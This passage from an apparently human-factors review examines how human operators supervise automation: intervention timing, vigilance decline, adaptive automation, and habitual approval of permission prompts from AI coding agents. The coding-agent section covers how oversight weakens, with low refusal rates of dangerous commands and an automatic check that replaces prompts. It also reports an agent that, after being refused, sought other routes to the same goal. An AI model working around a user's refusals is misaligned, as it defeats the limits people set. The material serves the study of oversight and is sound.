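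The 50% figure probably overstates what an average operator adds, because the nine collaborators performed significantly better than the other 22 participants. The comparison also combines two contributions, since collaborators changed the planner's proposals and added searches of their own, while the obedient operator did neither. Some of the gain might remain under management by exception, if plans went ahead automatically and the operator could still send vehicles elsewhere. The experiment doesn't measure what the vehicles could do without an operator, because even the obedient operator identified targets and approved weapon launches.

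### Stepping in too early or too late

When a drone announces a shot, its operator knows which action to stop and by when. Many forms of management by exception give the operator no specific action to stop and no deadline, so the operator must judge from how the situation is developing whether to take over.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem using proposals for air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Because no such system existed yet, they taught the proposed rules to four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, and asked them to solve invented incidents together around a still picture of a radar screen.

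In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting. It had just reported that it was starting to climb, so nobody knew its altitude, and they disagreed about where it would go. The group considered four responses, each less forceful than the one before:

1. **Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart.** Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.
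2. **Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand.** A controller who was busy with the emergency could not listen to them all.
3. **Take control of only the leading aircraft.** The aircraft behind them would still be choosing their own paths, and mixing the two could bring aircraft closer together.
4. **Warn the other pilots about the silent aircraft.** A useful warning would have to include where it was going, and nobody knew.

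One controller then asked whether they had to do anything. Another suggested that the incoming pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own displays. The controllers were responsible for handling exceptions, but they convinced themselves that they didn't need to act on this one.

Dekker and Woods describe deciding when to intervene as a double bind for air traffic controllers. A controller who steps in early must restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which ones the problem will affect. That slows traffic, adds work and irritates pilots who see no reason for it. Waiting gives the controller better evidence but less time, and means giving detailed orders to a few aircraft after the situation has deteriorated.

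Experience may not teach controllers when to step in. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether it was necessary. Controllers may then wait longer until a near miss scares them into acting early again. The designer of an automatic alarm faces the same difficulty in choosing its threshold. A low threshold interrupts controllers for problems that would have resolved themselves, while a high one alerts them only when a problem is already hard to solve.

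The evidence comes from a small group discussion with no time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would step in too late. There was also no comparison group working under consent. Consent might avoid part of the dilemma, because a controller who has to approve each route change has a regular reason to look at it and doesn't need to justify stepping in. But it would bring back the work that the new system was supposed to remove.

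Dekker and Woods propose that automation show how hard it is working to keep a situation under control, well before it reaches its limit. On the China Airlines 747 described earlier, such a display would have given the crew a reason to step in sooner.

Even a warning about a single, clear danger can come too early. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, people supervised five simulated drones and had to steer them around dangerous areas. One system flashed a warning as soon as a drone's path crossed one of these areas. Another tracked the operator's eyes and held the warning until a model predicted that the operator would not deal with the danger in time.

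Early warnings led to more errors of memory and planning, in which people see the warning, decide to do something else first and don't get back to it in time. Later warnings led to more errors of perception, in which people don't look in time. So giving operators longer to veto a change may not be enough. A second signal shortly before the change might remind those who saw the first and forgot.

### What airline pilots prefer

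Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical.

The shift for less critical tasks fits the earlier calculation, since a bad change then does less harm. The shift under high workload is understandable, but it is riskier because a pilot too busy to answer a request is probably also too busy to notice a change and veto it. Management by exception would spare such pilots the request but would not give them more time to find the kinds of error that hurried pilots missed in Olson and Sarter's simulator.

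Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. An override that is too difficult makes a veto useless in practice, as at Nagoya, while one that is too easy lets a pilot cancel a function by accident. The survey covers what pilots want and remember, so it doesn't show which arrangement they fly more safely under.

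### Who decides how much the automation does

Workload varies during a flight, so a designer may want the level of automation to vary with it. In adaptive automation the system changes the level, whereas in adaptable automation only the operator can. A change of level is itself a change of mode, so the designer again has to decide whether a system that detects overload may take over a task without asking.

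*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists several possible triggers for adaptive automation: an event such as the start of an attack, a drop in the operator's performance, bodily measurements, a model that predicts when operators will struggle, or a combination of these.

Sixteen young adults took part in the test of the performance trigger. Each participant identified targets from a drone, directed a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that changed position. Halfway through each five-minute mission, software could take over the identification of targets. It never did so in manual missions and always did so in static missions. In adaptive missions, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map so far.

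| In the second half of the mission | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes on the map noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Average time to answer a call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |

Participants also rated their overall workload, on a scale from 1 to 100, at 42.5 in the manual missions, 32.5 in the static ones and 23.8 in the adaptive ones. Results were significantly better in the adaptive missions than in the static ones on every measure except the questions about the situation.

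Automation clearly helped in this task, but the case for adapting it is much weaker than it looks from the table. Participants noticed changes so poorly that the software took over in all but 4 of the 64 adaptive missions, so they nearly always got the same help at the same moment as in the static missions. Fitting the help to the individual can hardly explain a difference of 15 percentage points when almost everyone received it. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they left out the participants who had not needed help, which makes the advantage harder still to attribute to adaptation. They also had no condition in which participants could switch the help on themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether the system or the operator should choose.

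A system that takes over unasked also has to detect overload correctly. Suppose it checks an operator 100 times and the operator is overloaded on 10 of them. If each check has an 80% chance of being right, which is within the range that Dorneich and colleagues achieved, the system would on average catch eight overloads and miss two. It would also take over 18 times when the operator was not overloaded. When overload is rare, most takeovers can be unnecessary even with a fairly accurate detector.

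Measuring the operator raises problems beyond accuracy. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that employers could later use such measurements to rank or discipline staff. A model trained on typical operators may also misread people whose attention or senses work differently, and reduce their control for no good reason. Longo recommends that operators be able to understand why the level of automation has changed, and to contest or override the change.

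Adaptable automation avoids these problems by leaving the choice to the operator. Porat and colleagues describe an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots switch between four levels of automation, from manual control to "plays", in which a single command starts a sequence of actions. The approach looked promising, and the pilots asked for more freedom, including using several levels within one task.

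However, the operator has to notice the overload and then take time to choose a level of automation when time is shortest. Frequent switching can also cause confusion. In another experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, operators did better when two closely linked tasks, assigning vehicles and planning their routes, had the same level of automation. Changing the level of only one task could therefore make the two harder to manage, whether the operator or the automation makes the change.

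The system could also offer to take over and wait for the operator to accept, as the HAVEit car did in normal driving. This applies management by consent to the level of automation. It protects the operator from unwanted help, but an overloaded operator may not answer the offer. When a mistaken takeover would do little harm, the system could instead take over with a clear notice and let the operator refuse by pressing one button.

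Handing a task back to the operator calls for more caution than taking it over. A system that takes over target identification unasked leaves the operator with one less job, but if it returns the job unasked because measurements suggest that the operator has recovered, nobody may be identifying targets until the operator notices. The system should therefore keep the task until the operator agrees to take it back. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the software kept the task until the end of the mission, so participants never had to take it back.

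## Loss of vigilance during long quiet periods

The experiments described so far mostly kept their operators busy, but many real supervisors have too little to do. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, reports that military drone pilots' shifts average 8 hours in the US Army and 12 in the Air Force, and quotes a Predator pilot who called 90 percent of that time "sheer boredom". An approval request may therefore reach an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour.

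### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of their watch, a hand moved round a plain white background in regular steps, and observers had to report its rare double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply, by about 10 percent, in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, also appears in more realistic work. Hart cites two studies of simulated air traffic control in which people missed more conflicts between aircraft, and took longer to spot the others, as a two-hour session went on.

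The smooth curve is an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow it. They also cite a study of people examining mammograms for cancer that found no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because a miss matters much more there than in a laboratory. Hancock has argued that experimenters produce the decrement themselves by giving people a pointless monitoring task. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks are artificial, but reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance.

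### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

A falling detection rate can mean that observers have become worse at telling signals from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity. It can also mean that they see as well as before but want stronger evidence before they report anything, which is a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

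*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An observer who cannot tell signals from non-signals has a *d′* of zero.

In the invented example below, an observer starts a watch by reporting 84% of signals and later reports only 69%.

| | Signals reported | False alarms | Calculated *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
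| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, not attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

The detection rate is the same in the last three rows, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to relying on it. The sensitivity estimate can also mislead. In the last row, the observer's eyesight and standards have not changed, but lapses of attention reduce both hits and false alarms, and the formula counts part of that reduction as lost sensitivity.

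Researchers have disagreed about the cause since they began using the theory. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), describes two papers from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting signals but no less sensitive to them, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found losses in a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues then argued that many of these losses were illusory. If an observer makes almost no false alarms at the start, the false-alarm rate has little room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

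Newer experiments vary the strength of the signal. Someone who misses even the most obvious signals has probably stopped paying attention, so this method can detect lapses.

- McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses.
- Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. The evidence pointed to the criterion and lapses.
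- McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, agree that a loss of sensitivity does not characterize the decrement. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out such a loss in every kind of watch, and the most likely exceptions are the fast, difficult tasks in Parasuraman's scheme.

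For approval requests, the change of criterion may matter most. One explanation for it is that observers expect more signals than they get, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this. An operator who has seen twenty sound proposals in a row might likewise want stronger evidence before refusing the next one, even while fully awake. (Agreeing from habit when requests are frequent is a related problem, which the next section covers.)

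### Why attention fails

The depletion account holds that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest restores. Consistent with this account, performance tends to fall faster when the task is harder or the observer is short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell further when the task also loaded spatial working memory, the short-term memory for where things are.

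The underload explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so people respond mechanically or think about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and reported more stray thoughts as time passed. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced mind-wandering and the decline in performance.

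**Shifting control.** A third group of theories holds that people's mental capacity stays constant, but they gradually direct less of it at the task. They may lose some control over their attention, or they may weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of the task against the appeal of doing something else.

These accounts predict different results when people get feedback without extra rest. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students watched a stream of blurred characters, about one per second, and pressed a key for each zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, and some students also saw their accuracy score. If vigilance declines because a resource is gradually used up, seeing a score should not slow the decline.

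| Experiment | Students | Length | Fall in *d′* without feedback | Fall in *d′* with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | 9 minutes | 0.60 | None detected |
| 2 | 99 | 18 minutes | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 281 | 18 minutes | Feedback made no significant difference | |

(The falls are from the first block to the last, in standard deviations of the students' individual changes.)

The first two experiments count against simple depletion, because both groups had the same pauses. But in the first, part of the benefit came from an early improvement, and from the second block onwards sensitivity fell in both groups, though less with feedback. The third experiment took place at a more selective university. When Robison and colleagues checked reasoning tests the students had taken, they found that feedback helped low scorers most and high scorers hardly at all. That would explain the third experiment's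 failure, but they looked for it only afterwards, and the setting had changed too. They also acknowledge that depletion could still occur if feedback makes people use more of a shrinking resource. And since their task could not separate lapses from lost sensitivity, feedback may just have kept people looking at the screen.

Depletion alone therefore looks like a poor explanation, but no other explanation accounts for all the findings. Hemmerich and colleagues report one experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. Later work did not always reproduce this pattern. Lupiáñez and colleagues expect that several causes contribute to the decline, in proportions that depend on the task and the person.

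### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Laboratory vigilance tasks usually last less than an hour, without distractions. Hart's experiment was closer to a real shift. She used the same simulator as the studies of 30-, 45- and 120-second prompts, but slowed the vehicles so that they took almost an hour to cross the map. Only one target could appear in each of the four hours. The software prompted operators to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

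Participants worked three to a room, each with a separate mission. They had food, magazines, phones and a second screen with internet access, and a camera recorded what they did. Software failures spoiled some of the data, which left 30 complete sessions.

The mission required about four and a half minutes of work in four hours, or 1.9% of the time. But participants worked for 11.4% of the time, because they called up extra plans and created extra searches. The time they spent working did not differ significantly between the three prompt intervals. People in the earlier, busier experiment had also been unwilling to wait 120 seconds between plans.

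From the recordings, Hart sorted each participant's time into three states:

| State | Examples | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Directed attention | Watching or using the display and doing nothing else | 34% |
| Divided attention | Eating or talking with eyes on the display | 22% |
| Distracted | Reading, checking email, sleeping, talking with back turned | 44% |

Participants were distracted for a little under half of the time, though Hart describes it as the majority. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

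Some participants performed well despite distraction. More than a third destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed none. Directed attention was weakly associated with better search and attack scores, and the association was of borderline significance.

The eight best performers were distracted 41% of the time, only slightly less than the average. The winner kept her attention on the display for 75% of the mission. The runner-up scored almost as well despite spending about two hours in a political argument, during which he looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Two others in the top eight were distracted around 70% of the time.

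Hart concludes that distraction can help people stay alert if they switch back to the task often enough. Cummings and colleagues drew a similar lesson about attention switching in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, their 2013 journal article on the experiment. The conclusion suits this mission better than many others. A glance every 86 seconds, the runner-up's average, is ample when vehicles take an hour to cross the map, but it would usually miss a 30-second veto window. The experiment also had no group without distractions, so it cannot show that the argument helped him.

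The results also don't show how to choose operators. People who played video games at least weekly did worse at destroying targets, although gamers had done better in the busier experiment. Six of the top eight performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants, but eight people are too few to base a selection test on.

### When a request breaks the silence

Mackworth's observers had to find a faint signal without help. An approval request is easier to notice, because it can flash and beep until an operator answers.

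Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish two kinds of vigilance. Executive vigilance is the ability to watch for rare events and decide whether each one matters. Arousal vigilance is the ability to keep reacting quickly to something that always calls for the same response, such as stopping an on-screen counter. Both decline over time, but caffeine, exercise and brain stimulation affect them differently, so they seem partly separate. Answering a beep draws mainly on arousal vigilance, while judging the proposal it announces, or noticing a problem the automation has missed, probably requires executive vigilance.

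Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which participants watched a version of Mackworth's clock while also pressing buttons in response to occasional flashes of light. Over the watch, they detected fewer of the clock's double jumps and answered the lights more slowly. Having lights to answer thus did not keep them alert to the clock, though the experiment may not show how they would have done without any lights. Participants were best at the clock when they were answering the lights quickly. A supervisory system could therefore treat a slow answer to a routine request as a sign that the operator's attention has drifted.

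### Does consent keep pilots involved?

Billings argues that requiring consent keeps pilots involved, which would counter this loss of vigilance. Pilots who must agree to each new phase of flight have to return their attention to the task before that phase begins.

One incident shows how the argument can fail. Hart recounts that in 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight lost track of the situation and flew 150 miles past their destination. The aircraft was an Airbus A320, Billings's own example of management by consent. The consent rule kept the aircraft from descending without the pilots' approval, but it did not bring back their attention. A louder request might have done so, and a single incident is not enough to judge how often the rule works.

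Hart's experiment is a broader, indirect test. Her operators' attention declined even though they had a plan to review every 10 to 30 minutes. Those who interacted more with the system also gave less accurate answers when headquarters asked about the state of the mission. More activity therefore did not mean more awareness, although the correlation does not show that the activity caused the poorer answers. Every operator received prompts, so attention might have declined further without them.

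The evidence for Billings's view comes from studies of interruptions. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, or a half-hour break, could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. In the experiment with the lights and the clock, a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both declines. An approval request breaks the monotony as a telephone call does, but unlike a break, it adds work. The benefit of a telephone call also does not show what the person knows about the situation afterwards.

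No study appears to have directly tested whether answering requests restores awareness or only the readiness to answer. Ruff and colleagues' two experiments come closest, but their results conflict and neither was designed around long quiet periods. To test this properly, researchers would run the same quiet mission with and without requests, stop it at unexpected moments, and ask operators what each vehicle was doing and would do next. They would also include a fault that triggers no request, to see which operators notice it.

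Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that a request gets a moment of the operator's attention and that its content determines how the operator uses that moment. There is more reason to think the pilot is following the flight, at least at that moment, if the request makes the pilot check the altitude and the cleared level than if it just reads "Begin descent?"

### Other ways to keep a supervisor engaged

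| Method | Evidence | Difficulty in supervisory work |
|---|---|---|
| Rest breaks | Reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments | Somebody else has to take over the watch |
| Periodic feedback | Reduced the decline in two of Robison and colleagues' three experiments | Quiet hours produce little to score |
| Rewards | Improved performance, but only briefly, in work cited by Hemmerich and colleagues | The effect may wear off within a shift |
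| A moderate amount of extra work | Sometimes prevented the decline | The extra work can interfere with the automation |
| Permitted distraction | Some of Hart's best performers were often distracted | The operator has to look back before anything urgent happens |

The case for breaks is the simplest, and it holds whichever theory of vigilance loss is right. However, breaks require a second qualified person, and the replacement has to learn the situation at each handover.

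Feedback is cheaper, but an operator who has made two decisions all morning has almost nothing to get feedback on. A system could insert test events with known answers, as long as the operator could never mistake a real event for a test. Training might also help. Robison and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who had practised detecting roadside bombs with feedback did better on a later test without feedback, though their performance still declined during that test.

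Giving operators extra work during quiet periods can worsen performance on some tasks. In Hart's experiment, operators who interacted more did better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well. Each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a loss of about 0.6 points in tracking, which Hart attributes to operators disturbing a job the automation did better alone. Hart also suggests adaptive automation that returns tasks to people when their workload is low. These would have to be tasks that people do well. Extra approval requests for trivial changes would also raise the workload, but they would be mostly manual work that required little judgment.

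### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory overview, that Patriot had succeeded against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring it. They consider the number of attacks on friendly aircraft unacceptable and attribute the attacks to "track misclassification problems", meaning that the system had given radar tracks the wrong identity. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado likewise found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

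Those findings concern the information the system gave its operators. Hawley and colleagues also warn that people who supervise automation tend to lose awareness of the situation and let their skills decay. But a fully alert operator who believed the label could have made the same decision, so the misclassification does not establish that inattention led to the launches. Crews expecting a missile attack in wartime may not have been bored, either. To show a loss of vigilance, an investigator would need evidence about the crews themselves, for instance that they overlooked information they would have caught earlier in the watch.

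Breaks and feedback might help a crew whose attention had drifted, but a crew that was watching closely and had the wrong label for the aircraft would need an independent way to identify it, and enough time to do so before agreeing to fire.

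## Routine approval and the offloading of responsibility

Routine approval is agreeing to requests from habit, without examining each one. Even an alert, well-informed operator who is in no hurry can develop this habit because nearly all requests turn out to be sound, and it is hard to break for the same reason.

### Ten bad requests in a thousand

Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are bad. The operator refuses half of the bad ones, so five bad changes go ahead. The operator also mistakenly refuses 2% of the 990 good ones, or about 20. Only about one refusal in five is therefore correct. The others cause needless delays or arguments, so the operator learns to refuse less often.

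The table compares this operator with one who has learned that lesson. Both tell bad requests from good ones equally well (their *d′*, the measure of sensitivity from the vigilance research, is about 2.05), but the second needs stronger evidence before refusing. The last column shows a person who approves every request.

| | Refuses fairly readily | Refuses only on strong evidence | Approves everything |
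|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Good requests refused | 20 of 990 | 2 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Refusals that are correct | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | None made |
| Bad changes that go ahead | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistakes in all | 25 | 10 | 10 |

The first operator, who reads the requests, makes 25 mistakes, while someone who never reads a request makes 10. But the first operator also prevents five bad changes while wrongly refusing 20 good ones. Reading the requests is worth the operator's time if a bad change does somewhat more than four times as much harm as a wrongly refused good one. Many approval rules probably meet that condition. However, operators hear about a wrong refusal at once, from whoever was waiting, and may hear about a bad approval weeks later or never.

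More reliable automation makes the lesson stronger. If only one request in 1,000 were bad and the first operator behaved as before, about one refusal in 40 would be correct. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of work on safety-critical systems, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) call this the "automation conundrum": as automation gets more reliable, people pay it less attention and become less able to step in when it fails.

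### Rare targets, complacency and automation bias

People have a similar problem when they search images for something that is seldom there. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

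Part of the explanation is the shift in criterion described in the section on vigilance, and part may be inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the larger share of misses to mind wandering, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped, inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. For approval requests, this suggests that occasional practice sessions with many bad proposals might help more than disabling the approve button for five seconds. The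 comparison is loose, though, because an approver, unlike a searcher, starts with a machine's recommendation.

The recommendation creates two problems of its own, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation requires because it is usually right. Automation bias may have contributed to the wrong shots in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite more reliable evidence against it. Approving a bad proposal is usually an error of commission.

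Habituation is the weakening of a user's response to a prompt after many repetitions. It does not depend on trust, so a user who distrusts a program may still click through its fortieth warning of the day. Telling users that the program makes mistakes addresses their trust in it but not their habituation, because they still see the same number of prompts.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask

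Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, provide evidence about approval on a larger scale than flight simulators can. They may stop to ask permission before running a command, opening a file or connecting to the internet. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions users who would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a piece of work, so they do not accept everything. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so even careful users would likely approve a high proportion of them.

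To find out whether users were careful, the company had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

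Habituation could explain that decline, but so could fatigue or a wish to be finished. The testers were also not risking their own projects, so people working on their own code might do better. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The company doesn't report what share of harmless commands the check blocked in the test, and that figure matters a good deal given the arithmetic above. Still, the test had a known right answer, which few studies of real approvals have. These testers would also have added little as a second line of defence, since they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through.

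Many users skip the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt had not helped because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

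### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared the habits of new and experienced users of Claude Code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a slower kind of approval, in which a person reviews code that an agent has submitted to a public software project. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions.

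| Measure | With little experience | With more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of the agent's work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Reviews that approve the agent's code | 27.9% (first tenth of a person's reviews) | 42.4% (last tenth) |
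| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. In this report's terms, these users have moved from management by consent towards management by exception.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of good oversight than they may seem. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate should rise when people stop approving each step, however well they monitor the agent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither figure measures how often users stopped something harmful. The default settings required approval at first,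 so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be users eventually changing a setting they never liked.

Reviewers' comments give some indication of how closely they examine code. Over time, reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented on it less, and comments fell most among the reviewers who became more approving. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June 2025, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' submissions barely changed. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Better code could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those.

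About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found little sign that those who reviewed code carefully were also more careful with approvals. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

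The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%), so people distinguish somewhat between risks. Developers who habitually inspected the exact code changes were also less casual about approving several sensitive kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that this habit gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how casually they approve actions. Developers on safety-critical systems reported casual approval more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The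 respondents were volunteers recruited online, and nobody checked their accounts against logs, so those who knew the risks may simply have been more honest about taking them.

### What an approval rate cannot show

Suppose two operators each answer 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad, and each approves 97%. The first refuses exactly the 30 bad requests, while the second refuses 30 at random and catches about one bad request. Someone would have to know which requests were bad to tell the operators apart, because their approval rates are the same.

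The approval rate also doesn't show why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners mentioned earlier, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and need not reflect growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way to reach the same goal, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit they had tried to set. Approving a request in such a system spares the user the further requests that a refusal would bring.

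The time a review takes is a poor measure of how carefully it was done. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, most likely because the submissions sat in a queue. On its own, that increase could be mistaken for a sign that reviewers were taking more care.

A system can get a better measure by planting requests with known answers, as the test with the 1,053 paid testers did. Airport screening machines already do this by inserting fake images of threats into X-rays of bags, so that screeners see threats more often and are more likely to catch the rare real ones. The planted request must never take effect, and the operator must learn afterwards that it was a test.

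### The automation as the other checker

Approval is often the second of two checks, since the automation has already judged the change to be good. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates how much a second check can help. If one inspector finds 70% of faults and a second, working independently, finds 70% of the rest, together they find 91%. This gain depends on the two inspectors working independently. If the second finds only 30% of what the first missed, the total is 79%.

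People often try less hard in groups than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. To test whether this also happens when people work with a machine, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm in the same room had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had found. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

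Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups uncovered equally large areas, mostly around 90% of each board, and took equally long. They also rated their effort and how responsible they felt similarly. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students in the robot's team kept moving the square as before but took in less of what it uncovered.

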